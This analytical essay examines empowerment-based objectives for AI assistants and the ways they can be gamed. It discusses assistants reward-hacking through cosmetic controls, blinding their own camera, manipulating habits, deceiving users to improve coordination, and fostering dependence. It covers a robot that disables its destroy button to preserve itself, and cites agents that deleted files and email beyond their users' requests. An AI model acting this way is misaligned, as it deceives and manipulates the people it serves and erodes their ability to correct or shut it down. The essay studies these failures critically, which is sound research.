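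Assistants can underestimate disabled people too. If an eye-tracker often misreads where someone is looking, many of their selections will be wrong even though they know what they want. An assistant that attributed these errors to the person would offer them fewer options, when it should recalibrate the eye-tracker.

Estimates of reliability go out of date for children and novices. Suppose a child's reliability rises from 2 to 3 over a year. An assistant that still offers six items leaves the child with 1.9 bits instead of the 2.4 they could now have. Reliability also varies by subject. A child who can't compare savings accounts may know 100 dinosaurs by name, so a single value of b for each person would be too crude. Heitzig and Potham allow reliability to depend on the situation, which also gives their assistant a reason to create situations in which people decide well, for instance by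 giving them more time.

### Can an assistant learn ability from behaviour?

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant might estimate reliability from observations. The study they cite classifies mental workload from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, but most assistants will have only a record of what people chose.

Such a record can fit very different people. Suppose someone uses a 19-item menu hundreds of times, picking item 7 on 53 percent of occasions and each of the others on about 2.6 percent. A person with b = 3 who always wanted item 7 would produce this record. So would a person who never makes a mistake but wants item 7 on 53 percent of occasions and something else on the rest. For the first person, a 19-item menu is best. For the second, every additional item increases power, however long the menu already is. More data of the same kind would make the percentages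 more precise but would not show which of the two people made the choices.

This is the same ambiguity as with the gambler, whose visits to the casino could be either choices or lapses. It is a difficulty for a goal-agnostic assistant, which still needs to know how well people carry out their intentions, because measuring that requires knowing what the intentions are.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people a goal. Du and colleagues asked players to land between two flags, so any miss was a failure of skill. Dean and colleagues could also assume a goal, because nearly everyone prefers more money to less, but they note that their participants may have kept the default because working out 12 sums wasn't worth the effort. If so, those participants were unwilling rather than unable, and they might read a list of medicines far more carefully. An assistant that treated their choices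 as a measure of ability would offer them too few options for important decisions.

An assistant can also use corrections to estimate how often someone makes mistakes. If someone picks an item and immediately undoes it, they probably made a mistake, and the assistant can record this without being told their goals in advance. But people can only undo errors they notice. A blind person who can't check the result may leave a wrong selection in place, so an assistant that counted corrections would estimate that this person rarely makes mistakes. It would then offer them longer menus when they may need shorter ones.

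Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly "wishful thinking" in the model of human behaviour. In the menu example, the convenient error is to overestimate people. An assistant that takes b to be 5 expects to give the person 5.2 bits, while one with the correct value expects to give 2.4. If a record of behaviour fits both a fallible person and a flawless one, any pressure in training towards higher scores will favour the assumption that the person is flawless.

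## Can the score rise without people gaining real power?

Even someone who never makes a mistake can have a great deal of influence over things that don't matter. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives two examples: an echo command in a text-based world, which prints back whatever the player types, and a mirror in a three-dimensional world, which reproduces every movement of the person in front of it. Neither lets anyone do anything new, but both create a nearly perfect link between what people do and what they perceive, and Klyubin and colleagues originally measured influence by the strength of that link.

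Suppose a player types 20 characters, each a letter or a space, and the echo command prints them on the screen. The screen can show any of 27²⁰ different lines, so the player has about 95 bits of influence over it. Empowerment can't exceed the information in the player's actions, so no quest or puzzle could give a higher score for the same 20 keystrokes.

Cannell proposes measuring influence on the state of the world, which stops a mirror from raising the score. Suppose a person can hold any of 1,000 distinguishable postures. Turning from a blank wall to a mirror lets them see their posture, which adds about 10 bits to their influence over what they perceive. Their influence on the world stays at about 10 bits, because their posture is part of the world's state even when they can't see it. The echo command is harder to exclude. If the game keeps a transcript, the transcript is part of the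 game's state, so the measure still counts the 95 bits.

### Eight digits and a thousand careers

Outside a game, a keypad that stores any eight-digit number and does nothing else raises the score in the same way as the transcript. It gives its owner 100 million possible outcomes, or 26.6 bits, while a free choice among 1,000 careers gives about 10 bits. A ninth digit adds another 3.3 bits, as much as multiplying the number of careers by ten.

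| Measure | Keypad | Careers |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 26.6 bits | 10.0 bits |
| State count, from 1,000 simulated choices | 10.0 bits | 9.3 bits |
| Effective empowerment, for a single choice | 26.6 bits if the person uses all numbers equally often, 0 if always the same one | 10.0 bits if all careers are equally likely, 2 if the person is equally drawn to four of them |
| Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2, no discount, each outcome one goal) | 26.6 bits | 10.0 bits |

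The state count narrows the gap only by accident. A simulation of 1,000 choices can find at most 1,000 outcomes, so it misses nearly all the numbers the keypad could store.

Software offers many chances to inflate a score in this way. An assistant designing an app could add 40 on-off switches for colours and sounds, which would raise the score by 40 bits. Those switches allow about a trillion combinations, so a button for deleting the account would add one more outcome and raise the score by only about a trillionth of a bit.

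A complete record of people's actions would be worse still. If a device stored every movement someone made, each sequence of actions would leave a different trace, and channel capacity would reach its maximum. The score would then stay the same whether the person gained a new career option or lost all 1,000. Even the person locked in a padded room would get the highest possible score if a good enough camera recorded them. The earlier calculation gave that person 0 bits only because it ignored everything except where they could go.

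The eight-digit number stored by the keypad is part of the world's state, just as a person's job is, so a measure of influence over that state can't exclude it. Someone has to judge that the number doesn't matter, and they can't tell from the keypad alone, because the same eight digits could open a safe or call a friend.

### Robots that learned to pose

Researchers have seen trained programs settle for cheap control, although those programs were developing their own abilities and had nobody to assist. In unsupervised skill discovery, a program learns a range of behaviours without a task. A common method gives the program a random code, Z, and lets it act. A second network then tries to guess the code from the resulting state, S. The program earns more reward the better the guess, which raises

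MI(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

This is closely related to empowerment, with codes in place of actions.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, examined what such programs learn on Ant, a simulated walking robot. With DIAYN, a well-known method of this kind, the robot learned to hold various postures on the spot but not to walk. The second network could read the code from the robot's joint angles, so walking would have added nothing to the score. Rescaling a variable also leaves mutual information unchanged. Eight postures a centimetre apart therefore give 3 bits, the same as eight rooms, and the postures are far easier for a robot to learn.

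*CIC* (2022) makes a similar point with an imaginary grid of 100 cells. A program with four codes can get the maximum score of 2 bits by moving to four neighbouring cells, leaving the rest unexplored. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) also reports that methods based on mutual information often produce static behaviour, because they give a program no incentive to explore further.

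These results weaken part of the case for empowerment. Cannell cites DIAYN and a related method, DADS, as evidence that programs seeking empowerment learn to run, walk and hop. But Park and colleagues found that versions of both with continuous codes learned only postures on Ant unless researchers helped them. Researchers often help by letting the second network see only the robot's position on the ground. The robot then has to travel to make its codes recognizable, but that is because a researcher decided that position mattered. Park and colleagues add that this choice leads the robot to neglect behaviours that don't involve travel.

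Cannell expects designers to avoid approximations of empowerment that fail badly, and argues that such failures would hamper a selfish AI just as much as a helpful one. Researchers did use methods that produced static postures, but they noticed the problem and looked for remedies, which partly supports this view. However, the failure might be harder to notice in an app with 40 cosmetic switches, which could appear to give users a lot of control, than in a robot that stays in one place.

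### When the estimate is wrong

Even if everyone agreed on which differences matter, an assistant would still have to estimate how much influence people have over them. Du and colleagues estimated this influence using the variance of simulated end states. They showed that this variance resembles true empowerment in one known case, a swinging pendulum, where both are highest when the pendulum stands upright and comparatively low when it has too little energy to swing over the top.

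But variance depends on units. Recording positions in units a hundred times smaller would have made the best weight in Lunar Lander, 0.001, act like a weight of 10. Units also affect how much each quantity counts relative to the others. If a measure combines position in metres with angle in degrees, a robot can raise the score more by turning someone's wheelchair on the spot than by clearing a path for it.

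The variance proxy also counts all spread the same, whatever causes it. Suppose a pilot in calm air can choose between two landing sites 10 metres apart. The variance is 25, and the pilot has 1 bit of influence. In a storm, the wind carries the craft to one of two places 20 metres apart, whatever the pilot does. The variance is now 100, although the pilot has no influence. An assistant that maximized variance would steer into the storm. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy is sensitive to differences in noise between states.

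Poor estimates may explain why Du and colleagues' method did so much worse than random moves in the cramped Overcooked kitchen. Effective empowerment did far better there, but it also measures something different, so we can't tell from the comparison whether poor estimates were the cause.

Myers and colleagues estimate mutual information with trained predictors. In principle, the resulting score doesn't depend on units, and wind that blows regardless of the person's action adds nothing to it. But a measure that doesn't depend on units also doesn't reflect how large an effect is, which is why the robot could score as high by posing as by walking.

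Trained predictors can also be wrong by a constant amount. Myers and colleagues point out that a constant error doesn't change which behaviour scores highest, and this holds as long as every course of action lasts equally long. But if the assistant can prolong a session and its estimate is 0.5 bits too high at every step, ten extra steps add 5 bits to the score before discounting, even if the person has no influence during them.

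### What a sample can guarantee

How far can anyone trust a figure for mutual information that comes from data? McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, studied estimators meant to err on the safe side. Such an estimator must return a value no higher than the truth at least 99 percent of the time, whatever process produced the data. They prove that, given N ≥ 50 independent samples, it will then, with a probability of at least 96 percent, return no more than

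2 ln N + 5

The result is in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. With a million samples, the limit is 47 bits, however much influence the person really has. Certifying the 95 bits of the echo command would require about 17 trillion samples.

An observer who sees 1,000 random numbers without a repeat can tell that the keypad stores many numbers. But the observer would see much the same thing whether it stored 100 million or 100 trillion, so a safe estimate must allow for the smaller figure. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes that the number of samples needed for such an estimate grows exponentially with the mutual information.

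This limit matters little for an assistant that measures one simple action at a time, because someone with six possible moves can exert at most 2.6 bits of influence per move. It matters much more for long texts or sequences of actions, where a cautious estimate would stop rising long before people's influence did.

Designers can drop the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos offer an estimator without one, and it gave realistic values in their tests. But such an estimate can be too high, and an assistant that compares many plans will tend to pick those it overrates. The choice of approximation also affects what a program learns. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) notes that mathematically equal formulas for mutual information can lead to different skills once designers approximate them.

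### An assistant that looks away

Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict the information in its own observations might exploit its reward. They don't give an example, but their formula allows one. Suppose a passenger in a driverless car says "go" whenever the traffic light turns green and "wait" whenever it turns red. The car responds only to the light, so the passenger's words have no effect.

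If the assistant can see the light, it can predict what the car will do without listening to the passenger. The words add no information, and the passenger's measured influence is 0. If the assistant turns its camera away, it no longer knows the colour of the light. With red and green equally likely, the passenger's word now raises the probability of the correct prediction from one half to 1, and the reward is

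log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit

The assistant has gained 1 bit by seeing less. Effective empowerment relies on observed behaviour, so a word that merely accompanies an event looks the same as one that causes it. An experiment would expose the error, since the car would still stop if the passenger said "go" at a red light. To see this happen, the assistant would have to influence what the passenger says or wait for the passenger to make a mistake.

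The measure also has to identify which actions are the person's. If it counts signals from a keyboard, a script that types random characters can raise the score while the owner is asleep. Cannell considers what happens when someone unplugs the wire that carries an agent's actions into the world. A measure tied to the signals inside the agent would record no loss of power. Cannell therefore argues that an AI must learn a general concept of physical influence instead of relying on one fixed output point.

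### Who decides which differences matter?

One way to exclude the keypad is to weight each part of the world by its importance:

score = w₁ × bits₁ + w₂ × bits₂ + …

If a career has a weight of 1 and a stored number has a weight of 0.01, the keypad is worth only 0.27 bits. But 38 such keypads would still outweigh the choice of career. A weight of 0 would prevent this but could exclude something important. For example, a designer who counted only work, housing and health would give an assistant no reason to protect somebody's piano. Choosing the weights means judging how much each part of life matters. People differ on that, so fitting the weights to one person means estimating what that person wants.

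With **learned representations**, training determines which features of the world count. A network compresses the state of the world into a few numbers, and the assistant measures a person's influence on those numbers. The designer still has to decide what information the network should preserve. The predictors used by Myers and colleagues learn to match actions with the futures that followed them. A keypad that stores every digit makes this easy because each sequence of key presses leaves a different record.

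Park and colleagues use a different criterion, distance. Their program tries to maximize

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, where ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

Here φ is the learned representation, s₀ and s_T are the first and last states, and z is the code. The condition prevents the representation from exaggerating the distance between two states, so the program can earn a high score only by changing the state a lot. In tests on simulated robots, the program covered more ground than earlier methods. Covering ground is useful for a robot that should walk, but distance is a poor guide to what matters in a person's life. Signing a contract can matter more than driving around the block, even though the pen moves only a few centimetres and the car moves half a kilometre.

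A more capable AI might learn from human examples what empowerment means. A reader of Cannell's essay doubted that this would be reliable, because people's own concept of empowerment isn't. The reader had no idea, for example, how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle. The reader expected an AI to base its concept on everyday examples that don't show how to apply it to unfamiliar cases, and suggested that people work out a formula themselves and teach it to the AI with many examples. To choose those examples, someone would again have to decide whether a keypad counts.

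**Goals from language models** probably wouldn't include storing a number on the keypad. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list of possible goals from what these models have learned about human goals in general, which wouldn't require data on any particular person. Few people have written that they want a keypad to store 48,213,907. If the list did include all 100 million numbers alongside the 1,000 careers, losing every career would lower the score by only about 0.00001 bits.

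It is hard to decide when two goals are different. Heitzig and Potham warn that a list of goals can be distorted or manipulated because some goals have many more variants than others, or are much broader. Suppose a model lists 50 kinds of nursing job and one kind of farming, and a person could reliably get any of them. Losing access to farming would lower the score by 0.03 bits, while losing access to nursing would lower it by 5.7. An assistant would protect the nursing jobs because the model describes them in more detail, even if the person wanted to farm. Someone could also get the assistant to protect a favoured activity by adding more variants of it to the list.

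As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham consider treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. But the result depends on how finely the assistant's model divides the world into states. If the model records each number on the keypad, all 100 million numbers would count as goals again. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of this level of detail among the things that could go wrong.

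**Long horizons** exclude control that soon disappears. If a cleaner resets the keypad every night, the number stored today has no effect next week. Cannell also expects the best plans for most goals to converge as the horizon grows. But the formula counts lasting differences whether or not anyone can use them. At a horizon of 100 years, someone who can carve any eight-digit number into stone still has 26.6 bits of influence, while someone who can choose among eight concerts tonight has none if the choice leaves no trace by then.

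## Could it score better by changing people?

The keypad and the echo command raise a score by altering things around a person. Some measures can also rise when only the person changes. Effective empowerment can, because it depends on people's habits. Mutual information works in both directions, so we can also write the score for an action as

MI(a; s⁺) = H(a) − H(a | s⁺)

Here H(a) is the variety of the person's actions in a given situation, and H(a | s⁺) is the variety left once we know what happened later. H(a | s⁺) is never negative, so the score for an action can't exceed H(a).

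Suppose someone has tea and coffee on the shelf and makes tea on 99 mornings out of 100. Even if the later state always reveals which drink they made, each morning is worth only 0.08 bits. A less settled person could score much more:

| How often the person makes tea | Highest possible score per morning |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |

An assistant could therefore multiply the score by twelve by unsettling the habit, although the shelf still holds the same two tins.

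The assistant scores better only if it can't tell what the person will choose. It might raise doubts about tea until the person no longer knows whether they want tea or coffee. Their indecision would then score 1 bit, the same as if they had come to love both drinks. Suggesting tea on some mornings and coffee on others wouldn't raise the score, because the measure takes the situation as given, including what the assistant has just done. A person who followed every suggestion would therefore be predictable and score close to 0.

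Suppose the doubts take ten mornings to work and the score is 0 until then. The assistant loses 0.8 bits over those mornings and more than recovers them on the eleventh. With a discount factor of 0.99, unsettling the habit scores 90 bits over the whole future, compared with 8 for leaving it settled.

The Overcooked tests could not have revealed this problem, because the program playing the person had fixed habits. The assistant could only lead that program into situations where it acted less predictably.

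Channel capacity avoids the problem because it takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions. The tea drinker's channel capacity is 1 bit before and after the assistant's campaign, so the campaign doesn't raise the assistant's score. But channel capacity is also 1 bit for someone who wants coffee and can't stop themselves from making tea. An assistant that maximized it would have no reason to help that person overcome the compulsion, and its score wouldn't fall if it caused the same compulsion in someone else.

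### Teaching people, or training them

Goal-attainment power is higher for the tea drinker who prefers tea than for the one who drinks it from habit. Heitzig and Potham describe a possible model of human behaviour in which people act from habit with some probability and otherwise deliberate. Let tea and coffee be the two possible goals, with ζ = 2 and no discount. A person who simply prefers tea would make coffee whenever they wanted it, so their power is 1 bit. A person whose habit produces tea nine times in ten, whatever they want, would get coffee only one time in ten, so their power is log₂(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.01 bits. The assistant therefore gains almost a whole bit by breaking the habit, but nothing by weakening the preference.

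As with the gambler, though, the same record of behaviour fits both people, and an assistant that mistook the preference for a compulsion would expect to gain a bit by interfering.

The measure also doesn't protect the person's preferences. It adds up scores over the same list of possible goals whichever one the person has, so the total stays the same if that goal changes. The assistant has no incentive to change what people want, but it isn't penalized if its other plans do so as a side effect.

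The AI has an incentive to change how well people pursue their goals. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to share useful information and teach skills, but they call this an intuition and don't prove it. In the menu example, raising someone's reliability from 3 to 4 would add 1.4 bits. A lesson could do that, but so could a drug that made the person choose more consistently.

Sometimes the easiest way to make a person's requests work reliably is to get them to ask for less. Suppose a person can make 100 different requests to an assistant in their own words, and it understands each correctly 20 percent of the time. Their power is log₂ (100 × 0.2²) = 2 bits. The assistant could raise this to log₂ (8 × 0.99²) = 2.97 bits by training them to use eight fixed phrases, which work 99 percent of the time, and to give up on everything else. Learning to understand all 100 requests 99 percent of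 the time would raise it far more, to 6.6 bits. But if the assistant can't improve itself, or can do so only slowly, it can still raise the score by training the person.

### When false beliefs raise the score

People's chances also depend on what they expect others to do. Heitzig and Potham warn that their assistant might give people false beliefs about each other where true beliefs would lead to worse coordination. Heitzig and Potham work through a case with two perfectly rational people, each of whom has one goal and can either give way or hold out. These are their chances of success:

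| | B gives way | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 3/4 each | A 1/3, B 1 |
| **A holds out** | A 1, B 1/3 | 1/6 each |

Each person does better by giving way if they expect the other to hold out, with a 1/3 chance of success rather than 1/6, and by holding out if they expect the other to give way. If each makes a definite choice and correctly predicts the other's, one holds out and the other gives way. But if the assistant convinces each that the other will hold out, both give way, and each has a 3/4 chance of success.

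With ζ = 2 and the other parameters set to 1, Heitzig and Potham's rule for combining the power of two people with one goal each becomes

P = −log₂ (1 / C_A² + 1 / C_B²)

where C_A and C_B are their chances of success. True beliefs give −log₂ (1 + 9) = −3.3 bits, and false ones give −log₂ (16/9 + 16/9) = −1.8 bits. Only the difference matters here, and it favours deception by 1.5 bits. The rule's extra weight on the less powerful person isn't the whole reason, because the two chances also add up to more when both people are deceived (1.5 instead of 1.33).

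An honest assistant could suggest tossing a coin to decide who gives way. Each person would then have a 2/3 chance before the toss, for a score of −2.2 bits. That recovers most of the gain without a lie, but an assistant that maximized the score would still lie. If it could get both people to sign a binding agreement to give way, each would have the 3/4 chance without being deceived. Whether the assistant has a reason to lie therefore depends on what else it can arrange.

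Heitzig and Potham write that the deception happens only when it increases total human power, so it is unclear whether it should count as undesirable. They nevertheless propose to discourage it by subtracting a penalty for the divergence between what people believe about others and what the assistant's model predicts.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a common measure of how far a belief is from the truth. If somebody is certain to give way and you had put the chance of that at b, the divergence is log₂(1/b). The assistant doesn't have to make either person certain of something false, because each gives way as soon as they think the other is more than 60 percent likely to hold out. Each then puts the chance that the other will give way, which is the truth, at just under 40 percent, a divergence of about 1.3 bits per person. If the designer subtracts w times the total divergence from the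 score, this deception no longer raises the score once w exceeds about 0.56. A penalty set to deter only complete deception could be too low to deter this partial deception.

The penalty also has problems that changing its weight can't fix. It covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so the assistant could still mislead someone about the world or about itself. It compares those beliefs with the assistant's own model, so it penalizes true beliefs when the model is wrong. And some beliefs become true because people hold them. If the assistant tells A that B will give way and tells B that A will hold out, both do as predicted. The assistant then incurs no penalty, even though it has decided which of them succeeds.

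### What separates education from manipulation?

A language course and a campaign of doubt can add the same number of bits to an empowerment score, because the measures depend on what people do or could do, not on how they came to be that way. Philosophical accounts of manipulation usually consider how the influence worked. On one view, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason, whereas teaching exercises it. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed another test, which counts influence as manipulation if the influencer tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the influencer's own standards for such states.

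The assistant manipulates A and B by Noggle's test when it deceives them, even though they benefit, because their new beliefs are false according to its own model. Quietly moving the coffee to the front of the shelf gives the tea drinker no false belief, but it may still bypass their reasoning. Training someone to use eight phrases could pass both tests if the assistant explained what it was doing and why. An assistant can't apply either test if its objective records only the resulting score.

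Another approach is to ask whether the person approves of the change, but their answer may differ before and after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem by letting a person's evaluation of events depend on a cognitive state that the AI can alter, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

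The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson but would later hate to stop. Carroll and colleagues point out that retelling a case can change how we judge the influence, even though the mathematics stays the same. We may therefore be unable to tell from the formal structure alone which influence is acceptable.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for an AI whose user can change, and finds a flaw in each. If the system judges outcomes by the person's final preferences, it may create whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy. Judging by the initial preferences can lock people into views they would have outgrown, or push them into lives they come to dislike. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The system encourages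 him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. It keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted that.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious standard, unambiguous desirability. A policy meets this standard if the person would rate it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing, in every cognitive state they could reach. The campaign against tea fails because the tea drinker, with their current preferences, would consider about half of their future drinks the wrong ones. A language course passes if the person would welcome it both before and after taking it. But the standard can rule out almost everything. In Bob's case, only inaction meets it. The piano lessons have the same numbers, so the standard would forbid them too.

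An assistant that maximizes empowerment consults neither a person's earlier preferences nor their later ones, so it couldn't apply this standard without estimating both.

### Can AI systems shift what people choose?

The following experiments help to show how much a conversation can influence people, and so whether an assistant with an incentive to change them would be able to. None of the experiments trained a system on empowerment. They measured which option people preferred, whereas effective empowerment would reward making people's choices more varied.

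*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared a neutral AI agent with two manipulative ones, one of which also had a set of manipulation strategies. Participants rated the options in financial and emotional scenarios before and after talking to an agent. In the emotional scenarios, they shifted towards a harmful option in 12.8 percent of cases with the neutral agent, 42.3 percent with the manipulative agent and 41.5 percent with the agent that had strategies. Since people also talked to the neutral agent, conversation alone doesn't explain most of the harmful shifts. The added strategies made no visible difference, which suggests that a system with the wrong aim can manipulate people without expert instructions. The scenarios were hypothetical, however, and people may be easier to persuade when nothing is at stake.

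*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested persuasion on shopping choices with real consequences. The researchers randomly marked one product in five as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time. When ordinary search results placed sponsored products prominently, participants picked one 22.4 percent of the time, a difference from 20 percent that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). In all four chatbot versions, the share was clearly above 20 percent (p < 0.001), even when the chatbot only ranked sponsored products higher.

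Participants then decided whether to keep their product or take cash. Those whom the chatbot had actively persuaded kept theirs at about the same rate as those it hadn't. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction. But the sponsored products may have been about as good as the others, so people had little reason to give them up.

A single purchase doesn't show a lasting change in preference. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned the topic (personal, non-personal or open) and the form (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice). Before and after, participants said whether they would turn to an AI or a human in situations such as talking about personal issues. The study reports that AI emotional support shifted these preferences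 even when people hadn't chosen it. This is closer to the change in habits that matters for effective empowerment. But all nine groups talked to ChatGPT, so the random assignment can isolate the effect of the topic or the voice, but not the effect of talking to a chatbot.

Other evidence suggests that AI's influence on people has limits. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They knew that the money was real and whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's nor the human's changed how they divided the money. With about 140 people in each group, the study could have missed a shift smaller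 than about a third of a standard deviation.

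## Does control exercised through an AI count as a person's own?

An assistant can also raise a person's empowerment score by becoming more capable. If it carries out every request, the person can bring about any outcome the AI can produce by asking for it. Suppose someone can bring about 4 outcomes alone and 4,096 by asking an obedient AI. They have 2 bits of empowerment without the AI and 12 bits with it. If the AI then doubles the number of outcomes it can produce, the person gains another bit without learning anything.

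The score would be the same if the person learned to do all 4,096 things without help. But teaching takes time, and some of those things may be beyond any human. An assistant that maximizes the score will therefore often acquire the abilities itself, so the person keeps depending on it for the results. It also has a reason to prevent its own removal, because removal would lower the person's score by 10 bits at every step.

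Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to protect its own existence, and they warn that it might gain more power than it gives people. In their example, it does research and tells people what it finds, but only the assistant can understand and use some of the findings. Their objective has no term for the assistant's own power. They consider it debatable whether growth in that power is a problem as long as human power grows too.

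### Employees, tools and obedient machines

We usually treat control as a person's own even when they exercise it through other people or machines. A shipyard owner can have a ship built without knowing how to weld, and someone in a powered wheelchair chooses where to go although a motor moves the chair. An assistant that ignored such control would assign no value to fetching a glass for a person who can't reach it.

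Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) don't consider someone disempowered if they forget how to navigate by the stars but now have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values.

But the shipyard owner can dismiss a welder and hire another, while a person who relies on one AI may have no replacement for it. The company that runs the AI can change it, raise the price or shut it down, but the person's channel capacity stays at 12 bits until the company does so.

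An AI can also misread a request. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported incidents. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another, a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A third user repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting her email, but she had lost more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. The most common failure, in 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what the user asked for. These numbers come from public databases of failures, so they don't show how often delegation goes wrong.

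Misreadings lower a person's goal-attainment power, but not by much. If the AI carries out each of the 4,096 requests correctly only half the time, the person's power is log₂ (4,096 × 0.5²) = 10 bits, still 8 bits more than without the AI. The loss is the same whether the AI does nothing or does something unwanted, unless the mistake also limits what the person can do later.

Users miss some failures because they don't understand the result. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so that it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went online with this fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

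### What dependence costs

Suppose a designer can choose between two assistants. With the first, a person has 12 bits while the AI works and 2 bits when it fails. The second takes more time to preserve the person's own skills, so the person has 10 bits with it and 6 without. At a 1 percent chance of failure, the averages are

dependent: 0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × 2 = 11.9 bits

skill-preserving: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 6 = 9.96 bits

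The ranking reverses only when the chance of failure exceeds one third, so an assistant that maximized the average would choose dependence unless it expected to be very unreliable.

The rule of Heitzig and Potham gives extra weight to times when people have little power, which changes the comparison. These are the results for a single step, with the rule's parameters set to 1:

| Chance of failure | Average: dependent | Average: skill-preserving | Their rule: dependent | Their rule: skill-preserving |
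|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 1% | 11.9 | 9.96 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 11 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| One third | 8.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 7.4 |

Under their rule, the skill-preserving design is better once the chance of failure exceeds about 0.3 percent.

Permanent failure also matters more than a brief interruption. If the AI has a 1 percent chance of failing permanently at each step, and the discount factor is 0.99, the person will be without it for about half of the discounted future. The plain average is 7.0 bits per step for the dependent design and 8.0 for the other. The two designs have equal averages at a failure rate of about 0.5 percent per step. An assistant that assumes it will always be available gives no weight to what people can do alone.

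### Does help from an AI erode skill?

Two experiments suggest that relying on AI can leave people less able to do things without it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 raised practice grades by 48 percent, but students who then lost access did 17 percent worse on an exam than a control group. The review also covers a study by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which 52 developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help scored about 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The help didn't make them significantly faster.

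*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports evidence that using AI can either weaken or improve people's unaided performance. In trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI help lowered participants' later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once access ended.

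Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for solutions may have been weaker to begin with. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic puzzle experiment in which people who requested AI help did worse after the researchers removed it.

Evidence from working life is more limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a 2025 study of experienced doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI for routine use, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. However, the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of detection didn't fall significantly.

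Even if explanations preserve skill better than solutions do, an empowerment-based assistant may have a reason to give solutions. A solution immediately gives people what they asked for, and the skill they would have gained from an explanation affects the assistant's empowerment score only if they might later have to manage without the AI. Designers could make an assistant withhold answers and ask guiding questions. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that such restrictions can prevent loss of skill, but researchers have not yet shown that people who use these restricted assistants end up better off than people who work without AI.

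### Two buttons

An assistant that people depend on also has more reason to stop them from switching it off. Heitzig and Potham study this with a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that destroys it. The person has y bits of power while the robot is active and a smaller amount, x, while it isn't. Each enabled button adds 1 bit, because it gives the person another choice. At every step, the robot expects the person to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q, if the corresponding button is enabled.

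The robot thus weighs the bit from each button against the help the person would lose by pressing it. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot usually disables the destroy button, because the loss would be permanent, but usually leaves the pause button working unless p, q or the difference y − x is too large. In their simulation, with y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot allows pausing if p is below about 1 in 11.

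That threshold may be far too high. The proof raises the person's power to an exponent, whereas the definitions earlier in the paper use the power itself as an exponent of 2. If we follow the definitions and set the rule's parameters to 1, the robot prefers a working pause button to none only if

p < 1 / (γ × (2^(y − x) − 1))

For a difference of 10 bits, this gives about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 11. The same method gives these limits for the two designs in the dependence example:

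| Button | Dependent design (12 and 2 bits) | Skill-preserving design (10 and 6 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause button works if the person would press it in fewer than | 1 step in 1,000 | 1 step in 15 |
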